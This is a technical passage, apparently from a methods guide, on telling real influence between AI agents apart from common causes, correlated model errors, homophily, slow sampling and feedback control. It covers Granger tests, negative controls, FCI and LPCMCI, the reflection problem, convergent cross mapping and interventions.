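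If the investigator has recorded z, adding z(t−2) to both regressions lowers A's coefficient to zero, because A's last move then contributes only noise. The lag matters, because adding z(t−1) instead would leave the coefficient at 0.5.

Often the investigator has only a noisy copy of z, such as a sentiment score calculated from the headlines. If the copy's noise also has variance 1, the copy and A's last move are equally good measurements of z, and the regression gives each a coefficient of one third. The transfer entropy falls to 0.059 nats, but with 200 observations F is still about 25. If the noise variance is only 0.1, A's coefficient falls to 0.083, and 200 observations would usually be too few to detect it. Thirty days of five-minute steps would still give an F of about 60, so a longer trace makes the false link look more certain.

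### What AI agents have in common

Any two sellers may share a supplier or a season. AI agents can also share:

- **The underlying model.** A model that stays the same cannot make two price series move together by itself. It makes two agents respond alike to whatever they both read, which turns a shared input into correlated behaviour.
- **A data feed.** The news example is a case of this. An agent that checks the feed every five minutes will consistently lead one that checks every half hour.
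- **A repricing vendor.** When a vendor changes its rule, its customers' prices move although none of them has looked at another's. If the vendor updates customers in batches, the first batch will seem to lead the second.
- **A prompt template.** Two owners who copied the same instructions may both have told their agents to discount on Friday afternoons. Moltbook's check-in file, which set the pace for many accounts at once, had a similar effect.
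- **An update date.** When a provider replaces a model, every agent that runs on it may change its style or its prices that day.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which every trading agent read eight comments from a shared feed each round. In one condition the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and every order moved the price towards the asset's true value. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, only 42% to 68% of orders then moved the price towards the true value, depending on the model. Nothing else differed between the conditions, so the comments caused the change. An investigator who saw only the orders might have looked for the trader who started the selling.

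The wording of a shared item can matter too. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran markets of 15 agents, five on each of three small open-weight models. When a layoff announcement came with explanatory text, the agents on Mistral's model traded at 74.7% of their opportunities, compared with 14.0% when the announcement was purely factual. Agents on the other two models traded slightly less when the text was included. The investigator should therefore keep the text, because a variable that records only that a layoff was announced at 10:00 is a noisy measure of what the agents read. A news item can also be a common cause for two agents on one model while barely affecting a third agent on another.

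### How often different models make the same mistake

Agents on the same model are far from independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports a correlation of 0.70 between such agents, so ten of them provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Several recent studies have measured whether agents on different companies' models are less correlated.

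*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) made a similar comparison using legal questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) ran 38 models on ten benchmarks and subtracted the agreement expected by chance, allowing for wrong answers that almost every model tends to choose.

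| Study | Measure | Result | Without shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models, mostly ten options | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Same wrong answer among models that fail | 87% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Correlation of errors | 0.56 | 0 |
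| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | Correlation of correct answers | 0.21 or 0.43, depending on the grader | 0 |
| Tieman and Markou | Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance | About 0.14 | 0 |

The figures are not comparable, and even one study's figure can halve with a different grader (fifth row). But every study found that models fail together more often than independent models would. The three judges in the fourth row came from three companies and were right 91–93% of the time, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

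Coming from the same company has only a modest effect on whether two models make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that it raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 to 7 percentage points, and that accurate models agreed on errors more even when their makers and architectures differed. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, 0.40 between those from the same company, and only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight model. A shared response to the same input is therefore most plausible when both agents run on strong models.

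Unlike these tasks, pricing a kettle has no right answer. Ross and colleagues came closer to a market by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removing the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. About half of the remaining variation in a single model's trades was shared across the models, so averaging over more models would not have removed that half. The models' general capability predicted how alike a pair was, but whether they shared a provider did not. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are not independent and the reported significance is probably too strong.

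Fewer studies have examined prompt templates. Hossain and colleagues compared two styles of prompt and found that, on one dataset, judges with the same style shared no more errors than judges with different styles. This result may not hold for templates that contain a schedule or a pricing rule. Investigators also cannot assume that competition will make agents behave differently. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises coordination experiments in which people diverged when the payoffs rewarded being different, but language models stayed as alike as before.

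Shared errors also weaken an old method of detecting copying, which treats a mistake that appears in two texts as evidence that one author copied the other. Suppose copying always reproduces the mistake. If an independent author who errs has three equally likely wrong answers, finding the same one in both texts triples the odds of copying. If an independent model would give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.7. An invented list name or made-up figure is better evidence, because there are many more possible wrong answers.

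### Why likeness and influence are hard to separate

Agents on a social site, or their owners, choose which accounts to follow. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) examines how such choices affect evidence of influence between people. Its example is the question parents ask, whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, because a shared love of thrills had made them friends, or because the bridge was collapsing under both of them. The second explanation is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties.

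The argument takes one short graph. Each agent has a lasting trait that nobody recorded, such as an interest in cryptocurrency. The trait affects what the agent posts and whom it is linked to:

```
A's last post ← A's trait → link ← B's trait → B's next post
```

Across all agents, one agent's trait may be unrelated to another's. But if an investigator studies only linked pairs, that selection makes one agent's trait informative about the other's. Because each agent's trait affects what it posts, agent A's last post then predicts agent B's next one, even if B never reads A's posts.

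For example, suppose half the agents on a site post about cryptocurrency on 80% of days and the other half on 20% of days. Links form only between agents of the same kind, and no agent influences another. If agent B and a linked agent A both posted about cryptocurrency yesterday, B has a 76% chance of doing so today. If only B did, the chance is 50%. Both a Granger test and a transfer-entropy estimate that used one day of B's past would indicate influence.

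Shalizi and Thomas prove that when such a trait is unobserved, influence is "nonparametrically unidentifiable." Without assumptions about the form of the relationships, a process with influence and one without it can generate exactly the same data, as the two kettle markets did. Even assuming that every relationship is linear is not enough to tell them apart. The investigator can identify influence by observing enough about the trait to account for its effect on either the posts or the links.

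One popular way to separate influence from similarity relies on one-sided ties, as in Christakis and Fowler's study of obesity. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this in 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anyone else. People preferred friends like themselves but tended to name those with a middling value of a trait that affected behaviour nonlinearly. The regression still showed an apparent effect of friends, and in about 77% of runs the apparent effect of the person named on the person naming was larger than the reverse. Lists of who follows whom are one-sided in the same way, so an asymmetry between an agent and its followers is weak evidence of influence.

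Influence can also be mistaken for a common cause. In another simulation, people of two types chose between two options by coin toss and then repeatedly copied a random neighbour, who was usually of their own type. After a few hundred steps, type predicted choice, although type had no effect on it. Similarly, if agents on the same model mostly follow each other and copy a phrase, an investigator who attributes the phrase to the model will miss the real influence.

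Several remedies follow from the argument, and each has a price:

- **Use a long record of B's own past.** In the cryptocurrency example, if the forecast includes B's last ten days and B posted on eight of them, A's post changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This works only while B's interests stay fixed. Shalizi and Thomas found in their simulation that adding more past values reduced the false asymmetry but did not remove it.
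- **Ignore the links.** Shalizi and Thomas suggest dividing everyone at random into two halves, testing whether one half's past predicts the other's behaviour, and averaging over many divisions. Because the test never selects linked pairs, it avoids the path through the traits. They warn that it may have very little power. It would also fail if both halves read the same news.
- **Bound the effect.** If an investigator could show how large an association likeness alone can produce, a larger one would be evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas propose this as future research.
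- **Control for the cluster each agent belongs to.** This will usually reduce the confounding without eliminating it, and a wrong division into clusters can make it worse.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily from a shared environment, such as the news feed above, and argues that researchers can rarely measure enough traits to control for homophily unless they control how the data are collected. Controlling for homophily may be easier with agents than with people, because many of an agent's lasting traits are recorded in its model name, instructions, tools and schedule. The agent's owner has these records, but a competitor's investigator usually does not.

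### Adjusting for what was measured

An impossibility proof does not show how large the error is in practice. Eckles and Bakshy (2017) measured it on Facebook in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*. For a small random share of pairs of a user and a web link, Facebook's News Feed hid friends' posts of the link from the user. Users shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw a friend's post and 0.019% of the time when it was hidden, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

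The researchers then analysed the data as if there had been no experiment, replacing the randomised control group with 677 million observations of users who had not seen the link from a friend. To make the groups comparable, they estimated each user's propensity score, the probability of seeing a friend share that link, and compared exposed and unexposed users with similar scores. They repeated the analysis with different information about the users.

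| What the estimate adjusts for | Estimated effect (times as likely to share) | Excess over the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.5 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| Past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 13.1 | 92% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All of these | 7.4 | 10% |
| Randomised experiment | 6.8 | |

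The full adjustment removed 97% of the bias, and its result was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. Most of the improvement came from one variable, the number of links from the same website that the user had shared in the previous six months. For the kettle sellers, the closest equivalent would be how often B had cut the price of that kettle before A became a competitor.

The unadjusted estimate exaggerated the relative effect of exposure fourfold but the absolute increase in sharing by only 13%, because exposure caused most of the sharing by exposed users. The experiment implies that about 85% of their shares would not have happened without exposure, while the unadjusted estimate implies 96%. That error might not matter much for deciding whether A had any influence, but it matters a great deal for estimating how often B would have acted anyway, since the answer is 15%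 of the time rather than 4%.

The comparison is less reassuring about new behaviour. For the fifth of websites that had been least popular beforehand, every observational estimate remained about equally biased, because hardly anyone had a history of sharing from them. Accounts on a new site, such as Moltbook in its first weeks, similarly have little history. Eckles and Bakshy also warn that their result covers one kind of behaviour on one platform.

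When an agent has no history and its owner will not name the model, the investigator can still estimate how similar it is to another agent by comparing their writing. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a program compressed two models' answers together than separately, after removing the effect of which characters each model used. On other tasks, excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the closest pairs and 0.086 for the most distant. Similarity of meaning did not predict shared failures. The compression measure is only a rough guide to how two agents will react to the same news, so adjusting for it would leave some confounding, as adjusting for the noisy copy of z did. It also requires many answers to the same prompts, which public traces rarely contain.

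### Outcomes the source could not have affected

A negative control outcome is something that the hidden common cause would affect but A could not. If A's past predicts it anyway, A and the outcome share a common cause. In the earlier Moltbook example, the posts kept out of public view were a negative control. For the sellers, suppose B also sells toasters, A does not, and B's toaster agent never looks at kettle prices. If A's kettle prices still predict B's toaster prices, something else is affecting both.

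A control can reveal a hidden common cause only if that cause also affects the control. In the news example, an investigator might use B's earlier moves as a control, since A's move today cannot have affected what B did yesterday. But the news reaches B after A, so the investigator would find nothing and be wrongly reassured. The investigator would also find nothing by checking a toaster price if the hidden cause were a shortage of kettles.

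A single control can detect a common cause but does not show how much of the apparent influence to subtract. Suppose the news moves B's toaster price 0.4 times as much as the kettle price. A's last move then predicts the toaster price with a coefficient of 0.2, and subtracting this from the kettle coefficient of 0.5 would leave a false influence of 0.3. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (2021) explains that earlier methods with one kind of control needed much stronger assumptions to estimate influence than to detect confounding. The paper adds a negative control exposure, which is associated with the hidden cause but could not have affected B.

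In the example, that could be a seller D on another marketplace, whose prices B's agents cannot see. D follows the news exactly as A does, with noise of its own. A regression of B's kettle price on the last moves of A and D gives each a coefficient of 0.333, and the same regression for the toaster price gives each 0.133. D cannot affect B, so its coefficients come entirely from the news, and their ratio shows that the news moves kettles 2.5 times as much as toasters. Multiplying A's toaster coefficient by 2.5 gives 0.333, so the news accounts for all of A's kettle coefficient. If A had moved B by 20 cents for each euro, A's kettle coefficient would have been 0.533, leaving 0.2 that the news does not explain.

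D is a noisy measurement of the news, but the noise does not bias this method. It did bias the regression in which the investigator included a noisy copy of the news, leaving a false coefficient of one third. This method does require that D and A not affect, directly or indirectly, the outcomes they are assumed not to affect. The arithmetic also assumes a single hidden cause. If a second one, such as a shared model update, moved kettles and toasters in a different proportion, the ratio of 2.5 would be wrong for it.

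### Algorithms that allow for unobserved variables

Some programs search for the whole causal graph at once. The best known, the PC algorithm, starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if its two variables are independent given some set of the others. It assumes that the data include every common cause. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) drops that assumption. Its output, a partial ancestral graph, uses different marks for "A causes B", for "a hidden variable causes both", and for links that could be either.

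In the news example, FCI could not distinguish A influencing B from the news moving both prices if the trace showed only the two agents' moves. Time order rules out B's later move as the cause of A's earlier one, but FCI would still mark the link as undecided. The trace might also show A's stock level, which affects A's price and is unrelated to the news. If A's price influenced B's, changes in A's stock should also predict B's price. If they do not, FCI attributes the link between the two prices to a hidden variable. Outages and randomised prices can serve the same purpose more reliably.

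This reasoning depends on faithfulness, the assumption that two variables are independent only because the graph makes them so. An agent that exactly offsets another's effect violates this assumption, so FCI would miss that influence just as a Granger test would. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* describes how researchers adapted FCI to time series, for instance by sliding a window along the data, and found that it missed many real links when each series depended strongly on its own past, as prices usually do.

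LPCMCI, a later member of the family, tests each link while holding constant the causes already identified for the variables, which makes real links easier to detect. In simulations reported in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (2020), it found many more of the true links than earlier versions did. The method still relies on faithfulness and does not handle series whose behaviour changes over time. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) adds that LPCMCI cannot tell apart all the graphs that fit the same independences.

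Independent results are weaker. Reiser (2022), in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, found that LPCMCI did much better than guessing but was far from optimal. It was best at detecting a series' dependence on its own past and worst at detecting delayed links between two series, which are the links most needed for inferring influence between agents.

*LUCID* (2026), which introduces a rival method, tested LPCMCI on nine of its ten families of time series. LPCMCI found 67% of the real links, but only 23% of the links it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.355, compared with 0.376 for PCMCI+, a related method that assumes no hidden causes. TS-ICD, another method that allows for hidden variables, scored 0.133 across all ten families, the lowest of the methods compared.

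*LUCID* acknowledges that the scoring was unfavourable to both methods that allow for hidden variables. It counted an undecided link as a claim that one variable causes the other, so leaving the link undecided in the two-agent news example, which is the right answer, would have counted as an error. Undecided links are more useful to an investigator who reads the graph itself, because they show where more evidence would help. LPCMCI also needed more than the available 10 GB of memory on the tenth family, which had 24 variables, so a marketplace with 20 sellers and a few cost series could be too large to analyse in one run.

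## Feedback, control and slow sampling

Influence can stay hidden even when the record includes every common cause. Agents that share an environment adapt to one another, which can erase the statistical pattern that every test described so far depends on.

### Snapshots that miss every second move

Suppose two agents each keep a number in a shared database, such as how many machines each has reserved, measured from its usual level. Every five minutes, each agent reads the other's last number and sets its own accordingly:

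```
a(t) = 0.8·b(t−1) + noise
b(t) = 0.8·a(t−1) + noise
```

The noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The influence is easy to find in a complete history. Adding A's past to a forecast of B from B's own past reduces the error variance by 39%, and adding B's past to the equivalent forecast of A reduces it by the same percentage.

Now suppose that only a backup made every ten minutes survives. Substituting one equation into the other gives:

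```
a(t) = 0.64·a(t−2) + noise
b(t) = 0.64·b(t−2) + noise
```

Each saved series depends only on its own past, and the two are independent. A's number at 10:00 affects B's at 10:05, which affects A's at 10:10. B's number at 10:00 belongs to a separate chain that runs through A's at 10:05. The backups contain only A's numbers from the first chain and only B's from the second, so no test on the backups can find a link between the two series, however long the record. Two agents that ignored each other and each kept 80% of their own last value would leave backups with the same statistics.

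The earlier advice to sample faster than the agents react does not cover this case. Backups every fifteen minutes would show each agent depending on the other with a coefficient of 0.512, so the sparser record is better here. The dependence disappears completely from the ten-minute backups only if neither agent's value carries over. If each agent also kept 10% of its own last value, those backups would show a coefficient of 0.16 on the other agent. If each moved 10% away from its own last value instead, the coefficient would be −0.16, and two agents that imitate each other would seem to avoid each other.

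Slow sampling can create links as well as hide them. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one series affects a second, which affects a third. In a record of every second step, the first appears to affect the third directly. Someone who wanted to control the third would then think they had to act on both of the others, when acting on the second would be enough.

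When only every u-th step is recorded, the sampled graph has an arrow from one series to another whenever a path of exactly u arrows joins them in the true graph. It has a two-headed arrow between two series, marking a hidden common cause, whenever some series reaches both in the same number of steps, fewer than u. Both rules assume that effects along different paths do not cancel. In the database example, the only two-step paths lead from each agent back to itself.

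### What investigators can recover from a slow record

An investigator can apply the rule in reverse and list every true graph that would have produced the sampled one. Danks and Plis showed in 2013 that this list generally contains more than one graph, even with unlimited data and a known, small u. For the database backups with u = 2, it contains exactly two graphs, one in which the agents respond to each other and one in which they ignore each other. The investigator can still infer a link if every graph on the list contains it.

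Hyttinen and colleagues compute such lists with a general-purpose constraint solver. For sparse graphs and u = 2, it handled 65 series within an hour, compared with 35 for the previous method. Estimated graphs contain errors, so often no true graph fits one exactly. The solver can then search for the graph that conflicts least with the more reliable findings. *Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning from Undersampled Graphs* (Abavisani, 2022) describes a later program that handles more than 100 series without being given u.

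Other researchers add assumptions to get a single answer. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed in *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data* that Granger analysis cannot recover the true relations from a slow record, even when it allows for effects within a single row. Tank, Fox and Shojaie (2017), in *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models*, assume that the noise is not normally distributed, because the shape of its distribution then provides information that variances and correlations do not. This assumption would not help with the database agents if both had the same kind of noise, because the two candidate graphs would still produce identical backups.

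*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) makes the boldest claim, that its method can identify the whole causal structure without assuming any particular form for the relationships. The method treats each missing value as a hidden variable and uses the same series' next recorded value as a proxy for it. This proxy is useless in the database example, because A's number at 10:10 contains no information about A's number at 10:05. The claim can hold only where an agent's value carries over from step to step, as a listed price does until somebody changes it.

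A better record of just one agent helps more than any of these methods. Tank and colleagues' approach also covers series recorded at different rates. If B's log kept every value and only the backups kept A's, both links would reappear, because A's number at 10:00 predicts B's at 10:05, which predicts A's at 10:10.

According to *Learning Causal Relations from Subsampled Time Series with Two Time-Slices* (2024), the typical solution is to intervene and compare the results. A brief intervention can still miss the influence. Forcing A's number to a new value for one step changes B's number at 10:05 and A's at 10:10, but changes none of B's saved values. The experimenter would have to hold A's number fixed for at least ten minutes.

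### An agent that cancels another's effect

Suppose agent A writes files to a shared disk and agent B deletes old ones to keep disk use at 500 GB. When A writes 20 GB, B deletes 20 GB. A daily history then shows disk use staying near 500 GB, with small variations uncorrelated with A's writing, although every file A writes takes up space. B only has to read the disk use, and may not know that A exists.

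B is a control system, a device that acts to hold some quantity at a set value. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) simulated a simple one for 1,000 seconds. An outside disturbance pushed the controlled quantity up and down over about a second, and the controller corrected it within about a hundredth of a second.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance (A's files) and controlled quantity (disk use) | Yes | 0.043 |
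| Controlled quantity (disk use) and correction (B's deletions) | Yes, both ways | 0.002 |
| Disturbance (A's files) and correction (B's deletions) | No, only through the controlled quantity | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero here, because unrelated series of this kind often have correlations that large. The correlations are therefore near zero where there is a direct link and almost perfect where there is none. An investigator would conclude that A affects B by some private route that doesn't involve the disk.

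The search programs described earlier, PC and FCI, would make the same mistake because they assume faithfulness, meaning that the only independences are those the graph requires. The usual defence is that an extra independence needs two effects to cancel exactly, which would almost never happen if the strengths of effects were random. Kennaway replies that a controller's strengths are not random, because a controller exists to cancel other effects. The near-zero correlations persist when the controller's settings change and when the record is longer.

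The failure also can't be detected from the data. Each of Kennaway's systems produced data that fit some causal graph perfectly well, but not the true one. Researchers had proposed a weaker version of faithfulness because, when it holds, violations of the full version can be detected, but Kennaway found that the controllers violated the weaker version too.

Because disk use is the sum of what A adds and what B removes, adding B's deletions to the analysis can solve this problem, but only if the record is nearly complete. In another simulation, Kennaway left out a source that accounted for a tenth of the disturbance's variance, and the correlation between the controlled quantity and the sum of everything recorded fell from 1 to 0.13. A third agent whose files nobody logged would have the same effect, because B offsets its files too. The correlation gets weaker as B controls disk use more effectively.

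### Control defeats forecasting tests too

Economists met this problem in monetary policy. Buiter (1984), in *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy*, showed that a central bank can use the money supply to steady output even though the money supply's past does not help forecast output. For the disk, let s be disk use above target and x the change that B makes each hour:

```
s(t) = 0.9·s(t−1) + x(t) + noise
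x(t) = −0.5·s(t−1) + error
```

Putting B's rule into the first equation gives s(t) = 0.4·s(t−1) plus noise and error. B's earlier deletions don't improve a forecast of disk use that already includes earlier disk use, and earlier disk use helps forecast B's deletions. A Granger test would therefore find influence only from the disk to B. But if B stopped deleting, the variance of disk use would be about 4.4 times as large, assuming that B's errors are negligible.

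Granger called this framework "academic, sterile and quite unrealistic", because real governments make errors, have information that the public lacks and use imperfect models. Buiter (1986), in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, added these complications and got the same result.

Buiter also says that the result holds however long the instrument takes to work, which is too strong. Suppose B's deletions free space only in the following hour, and B sometimes deletes more or less than its rule requires. Each departure then enters the record an hour before its effect, so B's past deletions improve the forecast, and a Granger test with enough data will find the link. A language model seldom applies a rule exactly, so its influence may well be detectable from its departures if the trace is fine enough to separate each act from its effect. At one-minute resolution, for example, the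 disk history might show A's 20 GB arriving at 10:00 and B's deletion at 10:05.

An investigator who can act on the environment can also find a controller with a test Kennaway describes, which involves disturbing a quantity that ought to respond and checking whether it does. Copying a 30 GB dummy file to a disk should raise disk use by 30 GB. If disk use barely changes, something is offsetting the file, and the investigator can then look for what changed by the opposite amount. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the controller to handle.

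Experiments on a controlled system are also easy to misread. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed beside a thermostat leaves the thermostat no warmer and cools the rest of the room, so the furnace seems to detect candles. Similarly, an experimenter who makes A write more files will see B delete more, and may look in B's prompt for an instruction about A, although B responds only to disk use.

### When everyone responds to the group

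Agents may also respond to each other within a single step of the record. Suppose two agents revise a shared plan all night, and the investigator has only each morning's version. If their entries have a correlation of 0.8 across mornings, A may be following B with a coefficient of 0.8, B may be following A with the same coefficient, or each may be following the other with a coefficient of 0.5. With suitable amounts of noise, all three produce the same statistics. In a lecture on *Identification problems in the social sciences and everyday life*, the economist Charles Manski compares this to watching a person and a mirror image move together. An observer who didn't understand mirrors could not work out which one causes the other's movements.

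The comparison gave the "reflection problem" its name. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a working paper that became a widely cited article in 1993, examined people who respond to the average behaviour of a group that includes them. Suppose teams of agents each maintain a wiki. Let y be the number of words an agent adds per day and z the daily target in its owner's instructions:

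```
y = β·(team's average y) + γ·z + noise
```

Here β is the team's influence on the agent and γ is the effect of its own instructions. Averaging both sides over a large team gives:

```
team's average y = γ·(team's average z) / (1 − β)
```

The team's average behaviour therefore reflects its members' targets, and the investigator cannot treat it as a separate cause. If everyone in a team has the same target, the expected value of y is γ·z/(1 − β). Agents with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 then have the same expected y as agents with β = 0 and γ = 1, who ignore their colleagues, so β cannot be estimated. If the average target is the same in every team, team averages do not vary and β is again impossible to estimate. Estimating β requires targets that differ within teams and average targets that differ between teams.

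Even that is not enough if agents can read their colleagues' instructions and respond to them. Let δ be the response to the team's average target. The coefficient on that average in an agent's output is then (βγ + δ)/(1 − β). With γ = 1, the coefficient is 1 both for agents that copy half of their colleagues' behaviour (β = 0.5, δ = 0) and for agents that respond only to their colleagues' targets (β = 0, δ = 1). If one agent malfunctions and floods the wiki while its instructions stay the same, only the agents that copy behaviour will write more in response.

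Manski also found that an investigator cannot tell from behaviour alone which agents form a group. Suppose the investigator groups agents by model and instructions, and these determine what each agent does on average. Every agent's expected behaviour then equals its group's average by definition, so the claim that agents conform to their groups will fit perfectly even if each one works alone.

### Restrictions that separate the two directions

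A known delay helps because today's behaviour cannot affect yesterday's average. According to *Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024), the reflection problem in repeated observations of the same people affects only responses within the same period, so the study uses purchases from the previous week. However, the period must be shorter than the agents' response time, and a delay does not address the lasting hidden traits described earlier.

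Knowing who reads whom also helps. Suppose A reads only B's page and B reads only C's. C's owner raises C's target, and C then writes 10 more words a day, B 5 more and A 2.5 more. C's target can affect A only through B, so the strength of A's response to B is 2.5 divided by 5, or 0.5. Economists call C's target an instrument. Bramoullé and colleagues showed in 2009 that a known network can separate β, γ and δ in this way. In *Identifying Peer Effects in Networks with Unobserved Effort and Isolated Students* (2024), one condition is that some students are three links apart, with no shorter route between them. Students without friends can help too. In the wiki example, an agent that reads nobody's page shows the effect of its own instructions alone.

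This method loses most of its power when nearly every agent reads nearly every other agent's work. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) points out that friends of friends add little independent variation in a dense network, which makes the instruments weak. On a wiki where every agent can open every page, access rights do not rule out any links between agents, so the investigator needs read logs.

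Another approach is to make assumptions about the noise. *Identification of Peer Effects using Panel Data* (2021) follows individuals over time and assumes that their random shocks are uncorrelated and, within a group, equally large. Any correlation between individuals' outcomes must then come from shared conditions or from peers. The assumption of equally large shocks is hard to defend for a team that mixes models or sampling settings, because some agents will be more erratic than others.

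### Convergent cross mapping

Ecologists face similar difficulties with predators and prey. *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for such coupled systems. It starts from the weakness of Granger's approach that the booksellers' price loop exposed. When there is little randomness, the affected series' own past already contains the effects of its cause. In one of the paper's simulations, two species affect each other at every step, yet their correlation over 1,000 steps is 0.005.

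Convergent cross mapping (CCM) uses the redundancy as evidence. If A affects B, B's history should contain traces of A, so it should be possible to estimate A's values from B's. To test whether A affects B, the investigator does the following:

1. Describe each moment by B's recent values, for example B now, one step ago and two steps ago.
2. For a given moment, find the few other moments at which B's recent values were most similar.
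3. Look up A's values at those moments and average them, giving the closest matches the most weight. The result is an estimate of A at the given moment.
4. Repeat this for every moment and calculate the correlation between the estimates and A's actual values.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with longer and longer stretches of the record.

If A affects B, the correlation should rise as the record grows, because a longer record contains closer matches. This rise is the convergence in the method's name. Estimating A from B tests whether A affects B, which is easy to get backwards. Sugihara and colleagues explain that fish records can be used to estimate the weather, but not the reverse.

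The method performed well on their examples. It recovered every link in a simulated system of five species, and it found that a microscopic predator and its prey affected each other in a laboratory culture. In Californian fishery records, it found no interaction between sardines and anchovies, although catches of one had peaked when catches of the other were low. Sea temperature affected both species.

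Convergent cross mapping can falsely indicate mutual influence when one variable affects another very strongly. In a simulation where X affected Y but Y had no effect on X, a moderately strong effect meant that Y could be estimated to some extent from X's history, but the estimates did not improve with a longer record. When the effect was extremely strong, Y simply followed X, and the estimates in both directions improved with a longer record. Sugihara and colleagues therefore say that an investigator must rule out such synchrony before concluding that influence runs both ways. An agent that copies another's number within seconds would produce this synchrony.

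A later extension, *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping*, repeats the estimate at different delays. If A affects B, B's history should give the best estimates for A's earlier values. If the best estimates are for A's later values, the apparent influence from A to B probably comes from synchrony. This check can fail when sampling is too slow for the record to show the delays.

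CCM also suits only systems whose behaviour is largely deterministic. Without noise, the database agents' numbers would shrink to zero, so nearly all of their movement comes from chance and CCM has little advantage over a regression. The same may be true of agents whose decisions depend heavily on random sampling.

### Influence among trained agents

CCM was first used on artificial agents in a pursuit game. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018), three predators chased a faster prey around a bounded plane. The learning predators used MADDPG, a reinforcement-learning method that, during training, gives each agent information about every agent's actions. For comparison, "Chaser" predators headed straight for the prey and ignored each other, while "Spring" predators pursued the prey but also moved as if springs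 connected them.

Predators chasing the same prey can seem to influence each other. Sugihara and colleagues present CCM as able to distinguish interaction from a shared driver, but Barton and colleagues did not rely on this. During testing, they made one predator move like a double pendulum instead of chasing the prey, and measured how much its path affected the others. They ran ten episodes of 2,000 steps for each type of predator.

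| Predators | Mean reward | Influence of the altered predator, by CCM |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 1.85 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring | 4.29 | Strong |
| MADDPG | 13.70 | Barely more than for Chasers |

The Spring result is a useful check because the experimenters had built in that influence. For the MADDPG predators, Barton and colleagues conclude that high scores do not prove coordination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the predators did not coordinate in normal play. They had trained with partners that hunted, and a predator that responds to a hunting partner may ignore one that swings like a pendulum. Altering one predator may also remove real influence. A predator that drives the prey towards another influences that predator through the environment, and one that no longer hunts is unlikely to do this.

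A follow-up paper, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018), proposes including CCM in the training objective, so that agents learn to influence each other directly. An agent trained this way might raise its score by shadowing a partner, whether or not that helped the team. Investigators therefore should not use CCM afterwards as evidence that the agents cooperate well.

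Barton and colleagues also switched learning off before recording the test episodes. Agents that are still learning change how they respond during the record, and CCM would match moments from before and after a change as if the same rule produced both. A longer record could then make the estimates worse, which would look like a lack of influence. The investigator can apply CCM separately to successive periods, but each period must be long enough for similar moments to recur.

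## Using interventions and natural experiments

Barton and colleagues learned about their predators by changing one of them, and the same approach avoids many of the problems described so far. The usual causes of an agent's acts, such as news, costs and other agents' last moves, may also affect the agent under study. An intervention replaces those causes. If A's owner cuts A's price on days picked by coin toss, and B's prices are reliably lower on those days, A's cuts lowered B's prices.

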